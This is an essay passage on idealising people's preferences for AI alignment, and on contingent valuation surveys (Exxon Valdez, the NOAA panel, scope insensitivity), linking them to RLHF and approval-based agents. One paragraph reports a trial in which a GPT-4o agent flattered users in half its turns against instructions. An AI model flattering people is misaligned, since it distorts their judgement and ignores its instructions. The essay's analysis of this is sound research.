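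1. To compare two lives fairly, a judge has to know what each is like for the person living it, and a list of facts isn't enough.
2. Knowing what some lives are like takes a particular character, or takes *not* having had certain other experiences.
3. Nobody can have all those characters, and all those gaps in experience, at once.
4. So no single judge can compare all the lives open to a person.

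Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, for instance, is never having known anything else. A judge who remembers a thousand other lives can't know that part. Sobel considers letting the judge live the lives one after another, but then each life would colour the next. The judge could instead forget each life before starting another, and recover all the memories together at the end. It is hard to say how anyone would react to that, or whether only one reaction is possible. Rosati also worries that a judge with the temperament to appreciate every possible life might be so unlike the actual person that their advice would carry no special authority.

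A defender can reply that hardly any decision requires knowing every life. Lonnie needs to know about two drinks. Someone choosing between two jobs could learn a lot from a month in each, or from talking to people who have done both, and people often compare options well with such partial knowledge. This reply seems right for most of what people bring to an assistant, and it favours Christiano's narrower proposal over CEV. But someone has to decide how much knowledge is enough. And the problem returns even with only two lives to compare when the decision is one like whether to have children, because becoming a parent can change the character of the person comparing them.

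### Are preferences the right thing to idealise?

These proposals, like much of alignment research, treat a person's values as a ranking of outcomes, which a utility function can represent. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected in 2024 that a ranking omits the reasons behind it. Two people might turn down the same job, one because of the pay and the other because she promised her father she would stay nearby. An AI that recorded only the refusals could not predict which of them would be more likely to accept if the salary went up.

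People may also be unable to rank some of their values. Even after long reflection, a person might have no view on how much career success would make up for losing a friendship, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see nothing irrational in that. If they are right, any process that produces a complete ranking invents part of it. They would rather have an AI follow norms that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

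The objection is a bigger problem for Christiano's 2012 design, which ends in a utility function, than for CEV. Yudkowsky's extrapolation takes in people's moral arguments and their wishes about how the AI should interpret them, and it could produce a set of rules. Role-based norms also need some idealisation. People can agree to bad norms out of ignorance or under pressure, so anyone who relies on agreement has to say which conditions make it count. Still, the point about missing rankings is a good one, and CEV has no special answer to it.

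### When reasonable procedures disagree

Joe Carlsmith, later a lead author of Claude's constitution, raised a more basic difficulty in 2021, despite his sympathy for idealisation. People's desires, beliefs and habits are a jumble rather than a finished set of values, and an idealisation procedure is supposed to turn them into an answer. There are many sensible ways to do that and they may give different answers, so something has to select one.

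The facts can't determine which idealisation to use, because they don't settle how long a person should reflect or how much weight to give to intuition. The person's present attitudes might, but people can be torn or mistaken about how to reflect. Appealing to their idealised attitudes is circular, since we would first need to know which idealisation to use. People's approval of a procedure after going through it means little, because successful brainwashing would also leave them approving of it.

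Perhaps most sensible procedures give the same verdicts. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and he accepts that an idea can be useful without being precise. Nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain, but Everest is clearly a mountain. An AI could act on the verdicts that nearly all procedures share and leave the rest to people, much as Yudkowsky wanted when spread is high. This would work for Lonnie, but not for someone like Ruth.

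Ruth has an offer of a job she would love in a distant city, and her father, who lives near her now, is becoming frail. She asks an AI agent to accept or decline according to what she would endorse after trying each life for a month. Let w be the weight she gives to the work as against being near her father, on a scale from 0 to 1. She starts at exactly 0.5 and takes the job if w ends up higher than that. Each month moves her part of the way towards a value t, which is 1 for the month at work and 0 for the month at home:

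new w = w + k(t − w)

k is the fraction of the distance she moves. Suppose k is 1/2 in the first month and 1/4 in the second, because her views have begun to settle by then.

| Order | w after first month | w after second month | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, then home | 0.75 | 0.5625 | Accept |
| Home, then work | 0.25 | 0.4375 | Decline |

If Ruth works first, she discovers how good she is at her job, then spends the month at home looking for a carer her father will like. If she stays at home first, she sees how much he depends on her, then spends the month at work worrying about his missed calls. Either way, she has a month of each life, and neither order involves a false belief.

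The disagreement remains even if first impressions aren't the strongest. If k is 1/2 in both months, the more recent month has more influence, and Ruth ends at 0.375 with work first and 0.625 with home first. If she kept alternating, she would keep swinging between about two-thirds after each month at work and one-third after each month at home. The order would stop mattering if each experience added a fixed amount to w whenever it came. Learning plain facts is often like that. Fred, for example, will want box B no matter when he hears about the diamond.

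### Why watching Ruth doesn't help

Suppose the AI can predict both of Ruth's verdicts perfectly. It could let her actually live through the two months, but only one can come first, and the person she has become by the end will probably be glad of how she got there. It could study thousands of people in her position and learn how often each order leads to each verdict. It could average the two orders, which gives exactly 0.5.

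The AI could also ask Ruth today which order she prefers. If she has a clear answer, following it seems sensible. But the AI would then defer to the present Ruth, whose wish to start at home might come from the loyalty in question. A designer could also favour one Ruth's standards from the start, as one formal objective for changing preferences does, but no observation would show which Ruth to choose.

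In Fred's case, the diamond is in box B whatever he thinks, and somebody can open the boxes to check. If idealised endorsement is what *makes* an outcome good for Ruth, there is no further fact for the AI to find beyond her two verdicts, which it already knows. Someone who thinks that Ruth's good doesn't depend on her verdicts can insist that one of the orders misleads her. But then her endorsement is only evidence of what is good for her, and the AI would need another way to learn what is good for her before it could tell how far to trust that evidence.

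Even an assistant that leaves the decision to Ruth, as OpenAI intends, has to choose which considerations to raise first and when to stop, and these choices seem to matter. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) examines a randomised trial in which people worked through the same career-reflection programme either with an agent built on GPT-4o or by journaling in a fixed survey. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful.

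Harari coded all 17,930 turns of conversation from the trial's two studies to find out why. The agent praised people in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, despite instructions to challenge them gently and not flatter them, but neither habit was tied to the greater doubt. The survey posed each decision once, whereas the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. They may have been the least certain to begin with, so the pressing might not have caused their doubt. The overall difference between the agent and the survey is harder to explain that way, because chance decided who got which. But the trial can't show which group saw their careers more clearly, and survey experiments that give some respondents more time or information have the same limitation.

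## How does contingent valuation work?

A contingent valuation survey gives people information in a planned order before asking them to make a decision. Large compensation payments can depend on the answers, so economists have had to justify almost every choice they make in writing these surveys.

### Why a survey is often the only option

If an oil spill closes a beach, economists can measure some of the damage without asking anyone's opinion. Fishermen catch less, and fish have a market price. Visitors stay away, and what they used to spend on getting there gives a rough idea of what a visit was worth to them. These are losses of use value. Losses of passive use value, also called non-use value, leave no such evidence. A retired teacher in Ohio might give up $50 to keep oil out of an Alaskan bay only because she likes knowing the bay is clean, but a spill there wouldn't change what she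 buys or where she travels.

Survey estimates can be large. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Carson contrasts an estimate of about $4 million for the recreation lost there with a survey estimate of about $3 billion for what the American public would pay to avoid a similar spill.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, point out that two people can lose different amounts from the same spill. If enough birds remain for a species to recover, someone who cares only about its survival loses nothing, while someone who minds the deaths themselves loses something. They also note that when there is no behaviour to observe, survey answers usually cannot be checked against outside evidence.

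### Inside the Exxon Valdez survey

The State of Alaska paid for the study that produced the $3 billion estimate while preparing to sue Exxon. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, using focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003). Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and completed interviews at about three-quarters of the eligible ones.

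The researchers began by describing the change, spending nearly half of the 40-minute interview on information, including maps and photographs. Respondents heard that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no species with extinction, and that scientists expected bird populations to recover within three to five years. They saw pictures of living birds but none of oiled ones, because the researchers, when in doubt, chose the option likely to produce a lower value. The interviewer then described a plan in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, preventing another such spill there but nowhere else.

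Next, the interviewer explained that a special tax on oil companies and a one-time tax on each household would pay for the plan. The researchers had considered higher oil prices instead, but petrol prices were too unstable because Iraq had just invaded Kuwait. Before the vote, the interviewer read out reasons people had given for opposing the plan, such as having more important uses for the money, so that respondents would feel comfortable saying no.

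Each person then said whether they would vote for the plan at a price picked at random from $10, $30, $60 and $120. Those who said yes were then asked about a higher price, and the others about a lower one.

The follow-up questions covered why people had voted as they did and what they had imagined. About a quarter thought the plan would prevent only some of the damage, and another 7 percent thought it would prevent none. Almost a fifth had volunteered that Exxon or the oil industry should pay for all of it. So many people were valuing something other than the plan in the script. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for these beliefs statistically, the median willingness to pay rose from $30 to $48. This is an inference, but a similar problem could affect simulated hindsight ratings, because a person who reads that a television will disappoint them may not believe it, and may rate the advice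 based on what they believe instead.

### Why a vote, and why a tax

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a handbook for governments, explains why researchers have largely abandoned the simpler format of asking people for the most they would pay. Many people refuse to answer or say zero in protest, and others give enormous figures, because hardly anyone has a maximum price for a landscape in mind. In a bidding game, where the interviewer keeps raising the price until the person says no, the starting price influences the final one. A payment card avoids this by listing many amounts to choose from, but the range listed can affect the answer.

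A single vote on a compulsory tax also gives people a good reason to answer honestly. Suppose the plan is worth $40 to the teacher and the tax is $30. Saying yes makes it more likely that she gets something worth $10 more than she pays. If the tax is $60, she should say no. This reasoning holds only if she thinks her answer might affect both the decision and her tax bill, a belief economists call consequentiality. It fails if the plan depends on donations, because she can say yes to encourage the fundraisers and then give nothing. The OECD handbook describes a Colorado study in which people indeed said they would pay more for an open space through donations than through a tax.

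The second vote in the Exxon Valdez survey weakens the argument too. Someone who has just agreed to $30 and then hears $60 may suspect that the government would waste the difference, and vote no to a price they would otherwise have accepted. Carson and colleagues kept the second vote because the extra answers made their estimates more precise and the error would probably lower them. Yes-or-no questions also have an upward bias. They tend to produce higher values than open questions, and some people may say yes to avoid embarrassment.

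### From votes to an average

A vote shows only whether someone's willingness to pay is above or below one price. But because researchers assign the prices at random, they can compare the groups and estimate how willingness to pay varies across the population. Suppose 70 percent say yes at $10, 40 percent at $50 and 20 percent at $100. A cautious estimate of the average counts everyone at the lowest value consistent with the votes.

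| Willingness to pay | Share of people | Counted as | Adds to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| $10 to under $50 | 30% | $10 | $3 |
| $50 to under $100 | 20% | $50 | $10 |
| $100 or more | 20% | $100 | $20 |

The average is therefore at least

10(0.3) + 50(0.2) + 100(0.2) = $33

provided nobody would pay to *stop* the change. That is a safe assumption for an oil spill, but not for new electricity pylons, which some people in a British survey thought uglier than the old ones.

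Most of the $33 comes from the fifth of people who accepted the highest price, $100. If the researchers had never offered $100, those people would have counted at $50 and the bound would have been $23. If the researchers had also offered $500, and 5 percent had said yes, the bound would have been $53, even though people's preferences were the same. The votes don't set an upper limit on the average, because someone who says yes to $100 might be willing to pay $101 or $10,000. The median is much less sensitive to the highest price offered, and lies between $10 and $50 in all three cases.

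In the Exxon Valdez survey, support fell from 67 percent at $10 to 34 percent at $120. Using both votes, Carson and colleagues calculated a lower bound of $53.60 for average willingness to pay per household. The 9 percent of people willing to pay more than $250 account for $22 of this. To estimate the average itself, they had to assume a shape for the whole distribution. One standard curve gave $97. A version in which a fifth of people had a value of exactly zero fitted better and gave $79.

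These choices change the total by billions of dollars once the value per household is multiplied by about 91 million households. The original study used the median, which gave $2.8 billion. The lower bound on the average gives $4.87 billion, and the better-fitting curve gives $7.19 billion. The median is roughly the tax at which the plan would just win a vote, but the total value to the public depends on the average, which is much harder to estimate.

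### How oil spills set the standards

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested valuing public goods by survey in 1947. Robert Davis carried out the first such survey in 1963, interviewing hunters and other visitors to the Maine woods. In 1979 Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein introduced yes-or-no questions about a stated price, in research on goose-hunting permits. Hunters knew what they were valuing, but economists were still wary of the answers. Paul Samuelson had predicted in 1954 that people would understate their interest in a public good in the hope that others would pay for it.

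Non-use value became a legal matter in 1989, when a federal appeals court ruled that the public could claim compensation for it. Exxon later held a conference to present the research it had sponsored, with the general conclusion that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for assessing damage from oil spills, then appointed a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics. Its main recommendations were to:

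- interview a random sample of the population, preferably face to face;
- ask what people would pay to prevent a future accident, because they may exaggerate the compensation they would need for a past one;
- put the question as a vote on a referendum, with the option of not voting;
- remind people, just before they vote, of similar places that are undamaged and of other things they could do with the money;
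- ask why they voted as they did, and check that they understood and believed the description;
- choose the design that gives the lower value when the right choice is unclear.

Most of this was already in the Exxon Valdez survey. But the panel also put the burden of proof on whoever designs a survey, and said it would call the findings unreliable if, for instance, too many people refused to answer or the values didn't respond adequately to the size of the damage. Since the answers can't be checked against outside evidence, Arrow and colleagues treated consistency among them as a minimum requirement. They concluded that a well-conducted survey can be the "starting point" for a court's assessment of damages. They still expected some overstatement, and thought no automatic correction would remove it.

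The panel also suggested that the government set standard values for a few reference spills, so that researchers could later ask people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than a reference one. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. RLHF also relies mostly on comparisons, and this finding gives some support for that approach, although comparing two oil spills is very different from comparing two chatbot answers.

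The largest application of these standards followed the 2010 blowout at BP's Deepwater Horizon well in the Gulf of Mexico. NOAA's research team spent more than three years developing the survey and interviewed 3,656 people face to face. The survey offered them a programme to prevent a similar spill, for a one-time tax of between $15 and $435. To convince people that their votes mattered, the team sent letters in advance on government notepaper. Support fell from 58 percent at the lowest tax to 28 percent at the highest. The team estimated that households were willing to pay at least $153 on average, or at least $17.2 billion across 112.6 million households.

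The estimate again depends heavily on the highest price. The 28 percent who accepted $435 account for about $122 of the $153. If NOAA's highest price had been $265, the same calculation would have given about $105, and the national total would have been more than $5 billion lower. The response rate was 48 percent, well below that of the Exxon Valdez survey, although the researchers followed up by mailing a questionnaire to households they had missed.

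Neither survey clearly determined what the company paid. Carson writes that Exxon settled for about $3 billion, which is close to the estimate, but about $2 billion of that was Exxon's spending on response and restoration, and only $1 billion was for natural resource damages. BP's 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for natural resources, and the reasoning behind it is confidential. The Exxon Valdez study may have had a more useful effect on tanker safety. The Coast Guard introduced escort ships much like those in the questionnaire, and soon afterwards one of them pushed a tanker away from rocks about 100 feet off.

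*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) has since replaced the NOAA panel's advice with broader guidance. It draws on two more decades of research and also covers choice experiments, in which people choose between several packages of features and prices. It separates practices with enough research support to recommend from those that remain uncertain.

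### Hausman and Carson

In 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published opposing assessments of contingent valuation in the same issue, one by Carson and one by Jerry Hausman. Carson had led the economic side of the government's case against Exxon, and Hausman had edited the book that came out of Exxon's conference.

Hausman's main standard comes from Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* They argue that without a market for comparison, a survey needs to pass tests of internal consistency, especially the adding-up test. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, illustrates this test with three groups. The first values saving Prince William Sound. The second is told that it is already safe, and values saving another, fictitious sound. The third values saving both. The first two values should add up to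 the third, but Hausman expects all three to be about the same. If each group offered $50, the two sounds would be worth $100 when valued separately and $50 when valued together. He believes respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly", and would give the results no weight in public decisions.

Carson first looks at whether the questionnaire describes a believable policy, gives people enough information and makes them comfortable saying no. He then looks at whether support falls as the price rises, whether income and attitudes explain the votes sensibly, and whether the estimate depends heavily on a few very high values. He also points to agreement with referendum results and with values inferred from behaviour, such as spending on travel.

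Critics and defenders of contingent valuation interpret some of the same findings in opposite ways. People are often willing to pay much less for a good when it appears later in a list. Critics treat this as a sign that the values are arbitrary, but Carson argues that economic theory predicts it, since by then respondents have already agreed to spend money on similar things. Hausman counts the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept as a failure of surveys, whereas Carson replies that the gap also appears in real transactions. The two sides also disagree over whether people who offer the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 are irrational or were given a poor description.

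The adding-up test is in dispute. Carson objects that it makes people imagine they have already received one good and paid for it. He also cites an experiment in which students failed the test with coffee and pizza. That result is a good reason not to single out surveys for criticism, but it doesn't show that the survey values are right. If people's values for pizza don't add up, an analyst should be more careful about adding up their values for coastlines. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) reported another failure in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, and a critic replied that the data were poor and the test was badly implemented. The two sides were still arguing in 2020.

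Carson's evidence from behaviour is strongest for things people use, such as fishing sites, so it gives limited support to a dollar figure for the teacher's concern about Alaska. Hausman is right to press that point. But giving surveys no weight still involves a judgement about what she has lost, because, as Carson says, leaving non-use value out of a calculation amounts to setting it at zero. Hausman would rather have appointed trustees work out what it costs to restore the environment, or leave the matter to politicians. Carson replies that the cost of restoring a habitat has no direct connection to how much the public values it. The NOAA panel's view that survey estimates can be a "starting point" still seems about right to me.

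Later work hasn't settled the matter. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answer Hausman's criticisms in *From Hopeless to Curious* but say the debate is still open. Edward Leamer, who sat on the NOAA panel, and Lustig argue in *Contingent valuation of environmental goods* (2017) that a credible analysis has to allow for respondents who don't decide the way economists assume, and that doing so tends to reveal how fragile the estimates are.

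### How governments use it

Governments mainly use contingent valuation to compare the benefits of a policy with its costs, and most of its uses have nothing to do with lawsuits. The US Environmental Protection Agency used it to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act, and researchers have used it to value rehabilitation for young offenders in Pennsylvania and a new baseball stadium in Kentucky. The OECD handbook, which describes practice up to about 2017, says that governments routinely apply stated preference research, and mentions official British guidelines for public policy in general and for culture. MARBEFES (2026), a European project on marine biodiversity, still refers to the 2017 guidance in its instructions for designing surveys.

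Agencies often can't afford a new survey, so they apply a value from an old one elsewhere, a practice called benefit transfer. Johnston and colleagues wrote their recommendations with this reuse in mind. A value that people gave for one river, based on one description and one tax amount, can end up in decisions about rivers they have never heard of. RLHF does something similar when the reward model scores answers that no person has rated. The comparison is only an inference, but in both cases a mistake in the original judgments can spread well beyond the people who made them.

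## Do stated values grow with the size of what is valued?

People who would pay to clean one lake should usually pay more to clean ten. Economists call the amount of a good its scope, and scope insensitivity means that stated values rise little or not at all as that amount grows. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon funded the best-known case, a survey experiment about bird deaths.

### 2,000 birds or 200,000

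In 1991 William Desvousges and his colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers in two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying after landing in open ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would keep the birds out. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds the nets would save each year, which was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Each person wrote the most their household would agree to pay per year, through higher prices.

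*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reports average stated values of $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

Scope elasticity puts a number on this. It is roughly the percentage by which the value rises when the amount rises by 1 percent. If people value an amount N₁ at W₁ and a larger amount N₂ at W₂, the elasticity is

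ln(W₂/W₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the number of birds doubles the value, and 0 means that the number makes no difference. Between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, the elasticity is ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. At that rate, people would pay only about 5 percent more to save ten times as many birds. Answers varied so much that the $8 difference could easily be chance, but even the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval puts the elasticity at only about 0.1.

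Carson objects that the shoppers also read what share of the region's birds was dying, which ranged from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%". An ecologist might reasonably consider all of these losses minor. When Michael Hanemann repeated the experiment in a mall with losses of 1 percent and 10 percent, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

This is a good answer for people who care only whether the population survives, but it works less well for people who mind birds dying in oil, since a hundred times as many die. It also doesn't explain a companion experiment in which other shoppers valued protection from either small oil spills or all oil spills, with similar results.

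Kahneman and colleagues list other surveys in which stated values rose more with the amount, though never in proportion to it. The elasticities in this table are calculated from the figures they give.

| What people valued | Amount multiplied by | Stated value multiplied by | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
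| Road injuries prevented | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| Lower risk from chlorinated water | about 600 | about 4 | 0.22 |

The drinking-water figures come from Carson and Robert Mitchell, who both defend contingent valuation. People offered about four times as much to remove a risk about 600 times as large, so the implied value of preventing one death was about 150 times lower for the larger risk.

One famous example of stated values barely growing with scope is weaker than its reputation. Kahneman reported in the 1980s that Toronto residents would pay only a little more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one small area. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, re-examined the original graph and found a difference of about 50 percent. Nobody had published a statistical test of that difference.

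### Embedding

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, described a related problem, which they called embedding. In a telephone survey of the Vancouver area, one group valued a broad package of environmental services, including parks, wildlife, clean air and preparation for disasters. They then allocated part of their total to disaster preparedness, and part of that to rescue equipment and staff. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and staff. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, reproduces the averages.

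| Good | Started with full package | Started with disaster preparedness | Rescue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full package | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People's first answers were $136, $152 and $123, with no significant difference between the medians, even though the full package contains everything else in the table. This is another example of scope insensitivity. The bottom row shows a different oddity, with people valuing the same rescue equipment at $123 or $14 depending on which item the questions started with.

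Carson would expect some drop, since people have already committed $136 to similar things, and he argues that large drops should be common. The Vancouver researchers also asked for a share of an amount that people had already stated, so money for rescue equipment left less for clean air. Still, Kahneman and colleagues cite a survey in which people valued protection from oil spills off Alaska at $85 on its own and at 29 cents as a share of a broader environmental programme. A tighter budget seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

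Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction. Someone who gives $100 to a good cause feels they have done their part, and may feel much the same whether the money cleans one lake or a hundred. If so, the amount they state is closer to a donation than to a price for the lakes.

### Why the amount matters so little

Kahneman and Knetsch linked moral satisfaction to "warm glow", the economist James Andreoni's term for the benefit that donors get from giving itself, apart from what the money achieves. Suppose a household's stated value has a fixed part g, for the warm glow, plus an amount v for each of N birds:

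W = g + vN

With stated values of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, g would then be about $79.92 and v about 0.004 cents, so nearly all of the stated value would be warm glow.

Bishop argues that warm glow is a real benefit and belongs in the estimate. He also says it shouldn't make a survey fail a scope test unless people care about nothing else, because anyone who cares about the birds will pay more to save more of them. He is right that they would pay more, but if v is this small, a survey of normal size could easily miss the increase. Bishop separates warm glow from the idea that respondents enjoy feeling generous for free because nobody collects the money, and he finds little evidence for that idea.

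Experiments with ordinary goods are a problem for both ideas. Poe, in *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices*, describes an experiment in which people bid real money for orange juice. They offered an average of 2.40 Canadian dollars when the juice came first, but 1.67 when it came after larger bundles that included it. Moral satisfaction is unlikely to explain this difference, since people were buying the juice for themselves. The effect disappeared when the same experimenters had people bid on bundles that would go to charity, which is the opposite of what moral satisfaction would predict.

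Kahneman and colleagues now favour a different explanation, that people judge by a mental image. A shopper reading about the oil ponds pictures one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, however many are dying, and the strength of the feeling this image evokes determines how much the shopper offers to pay. People can still take the number of birds into account if something draws their attention to it, but they seem to treat it as an extra consideration when they should multiply by it.

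In an unpublished study, Kahneman and Ritov varied both the species in a coastal preserve and how far its population had fallen. A steeper fall raised the response by about the same amount for a well-loved species as for an obscure one, whether people rated the problem's importance or divided up a $40 contribution. If people had multiplied the value of the species by the size of the fall, the steeper fall would have mattered more for the well-loved species.

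Baron and Greene (1996) reached a similar view after 11 experiments, reported in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*. Their results generally didn't fit warm glow or the idea that people set a budget for each type of cause. They favour prominence as an explanation, meaning that people answer mainly from whichever feature stands out most. Baron (1997) adds in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that people often judge how important a good is and ignore how much of it is on offer.

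Another possibility is that people care less about each additional bird. This is sometimes a good explanation. Residents of northern Wisconsin, for example, would pay more for a population of 300 wolves than for 800, because many feared that the larger number would threaten pets, livestock and deer. But diminishing value explains the mall answers only if a household values each of the first 2,000 birds at 4 cents and each of the next 198,000 at about a thousandth of that. Waterfowl don't threaten pets or livestock, and it is difficult to think of another reason for wanting so few of them saved.

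Respondents may also doubt that a large programme will work. But if they valued birds in proportion to their number, doubt could explain their answers only if they thought the nets about 90 times less likely to save 200,000 birds than 2,000. Doubt more plausibly explains smaller shortfalls.

Carson blames much of the insensitivity to size on how researchers design and run surveys. When a description is vague, people fill in the gaps and may value something broader than the researchers intended. Researchers can also unknowingly offer the same good twice. If a plan would buy a habitat to protect two endangered species, respondents may reasonably assume that it would also protect three others living there, which makes it the same good as a plan to protect all five.

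The mall questionnaire took only 10 to 12 minutes. Focus groups had shown that many people guessed what a programme would cost instead of deciding what it was worth to them, so Desvousges and his colleagues changed the wording to prevent this. Anyone who still guessed the cost would have had little reason to give different answers in the three versions, because they all described the same kind of nets.

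Several of these explanations are probably true at once. The mental image explanation fits the bird results better than the orange juice results, where the order of the questions seems to have an effect of its own.

### Surveys that pass

Carson found more than 30 tests in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger good, mostly in surveys where passive use value was important. Two of these surveys used face-to-face interviews with the general public, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone at Kakadu in Australia. In both, people valued the larger good at nearly twice the smaller one. Desvousges, one of the method's best-known critics, later published a review with two colleagues that also includes many passes, according to Bishop. The result can also depend on the question format, as in a study Bishop cites that passed with yes-or-no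 questions but failed with open-ended ones like those in the malls.

Kahneman and colleagues think the Los Angeles survey proves less than Carson claims. The smaller programme would have helped two little-known species of fish, while the larger one would also have helped bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People may have offered more because they like eagles. The result shows that respondents noticed what the programme included, but not how they would respond to a larger number of the same fish.

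The 30 tests are still enough to reject the claim that stated values never respond to scope, but it is much more doubtful that they respond enough. In *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026) define strong insensitivity as values barely changing with scope, and weak insensitivity as values rising less than in proportion to it. Their survey on reducing the risk of death from cardiovascular disease found partial insensitivity, even though they had emphasised to respondents that the results would go to government institutions. A more realistic survey therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

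### How much more is enough?

A survey passes a scope test if people pay more for the larger good, even if the difference is tiny. Hausman's adding-up test is stricter. For two goods A and B, it requires that

W(A and B) = W(A) + W(B, for someone who already has A and has paid for it)

Suppose a household would pay $50 to clean one lake and, once that lake is clean and paid for, $20 to clean another. It should offer $70 for both. If it offers $55, it passes the scope test, because $55 is more than $50, but fails the adding-up test. The adding-up test doesn't require values to grow in proportion to the number of lakes, since the second lake can be worth much less than the first.

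Poe counts only two surveys that allow a proper test of whether the values people state for the parts of a good add up to the value they state for the whole, and the results are mixed. In one, the values added up when the researchers divided the good into two parts but not when they divided it into three. In the other, a study of river and lake quality by Desvousges, Mathews and Train, the good was divided into four parts and the values did not add up. Kahneman and colleagues would be very surprised if values reliably added up, because they think neglect of quantity is a basic feature of human judgement that better instructions won't overcome.

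The coffee-and-pizza experiment that Carson cites in reply used real vouchers and money, and people failed three of its four adding-up tests. Poe considers it a strength of surveys that their answers resemble people's actual choices in this way, but the resemblance doesn't make the values any safer to add together.

### Judging two things together

People who see only one version of a question have little to compare its number with. They may not know whether 200,000 dead birds is a lot until they see it next to 2,000. Choice experiments show people different amounts side by side, and Foster and Mourato (2003) found that the values they produced were more sensitive to scope than those from a parallel contingent valuation survey.

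Considering two problems together can also reverse their ranking. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors to rate the importance of two problems, damage to Asian coral reefs from cyanide fishing and a rise in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among elderly people. Each visitor rated one problem alone, then the other with both in mind. When rated first, the reefs averaged 3.78 and the cancer 3.24. When rated second, the reefs averaged 3.62 and the cancer 4.26. In another study by the same researchers, people were willing to pay more to address the cancer even when they considered each problem alone, but the gap widened from $24 to $50 when they had both in mind.

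Kahneman and colleagues suggest that when people consider a problem on its own, they compare it with others of the same kind. Most people would call an eagle big and a small car small, although the car is far bigger. Similarly, damage to coral reefs is serious for an ecological problem, while this cancer is fairly minor for a public health problem. People consider whether human health matters more than reefs only when they have to compare the two.

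### A rescue budget for an AI

Applying these findings to hindsight ratings of AI is again an inference, but there is some reason to expect ratings to behave like dollar values. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) had people judge 37 public issues by willingness to pay, political support, importance or expected satisfaction from contributing. The issues ranked in much the same order on all four measures, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87.

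Suppose an AI agent can carry out only one of two rescues. The small one will certainly save 2,000 birds. The large one will save 200,000 birds of the same kind if it works and none if it fails. The agent predicts how strongly people would later approve of each outcome, considered by itself, and picks the rescue with the higher expected approval. Assume that the scores are 80 for the small rescue, 88 for a successful large one and 0 for a failure, and that every bird matters equally.

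If both rescues are sure to work, the agent correctly picks the large one. Even a very weak response to scope is enough when nothing else differs and the predictions are exact. But if the large rescue has only a 50 percent chance of working, its expected approval is 44, so the agent picks the small one and saves 2,000 birds instead of an expected 100,000.

With a scope elasticity of e, the agent makes this choice whenever the large rescue's chance of success is below 100^(−e).

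| Scope elasticity of approval | Agent picks the small rescue if the large one's chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 0.02, as for the birds | 91% |
| 0.22, as for drinking water | 36% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

The agent should switch to the large rescue when its chance of success reaches 1 percent, because both rescues then save 2,000 birds on average. An elasticity of 0.5 would probably pass a scope test easily, but with it the agent would still turn down a large rescue with a 9 percent chance of success, which would save 18,000 birds on average. If approval rises just as slowly with the number of people, including future people, the same arithmetic applies.

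The agent could also choose the wrong rescue for reasons other than risk. If people liked the species in the small rescue 15 percent more, that rescue would score 92 and the agent would choose it. If answers varied as much as they did in the malls, and about 280 people rated each rescue, the small one would score higher by chance about three times in ten. And if the budget could instead pay for two separate rescues of 2,000 birds, an agent that added their scores would get 160 and prefer saving 4,000 birds to saving 200,000. This last mistake is a failure of adding up, and it would happen even if every rescue were certain to work and every score were exact.

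Direct comparison fixes the simplest of these errors. If people had to choose whether the money saved 2,000 or 200,000 of the same bird, nearly everyone would presumably choose the larger number. Comparing the options directly would deal with most of the random variation, and probably with small differences in how much people like the species. It would also expose the adding-up mistake, as long as someone presented the two small rescues together as the alternative to the large one.

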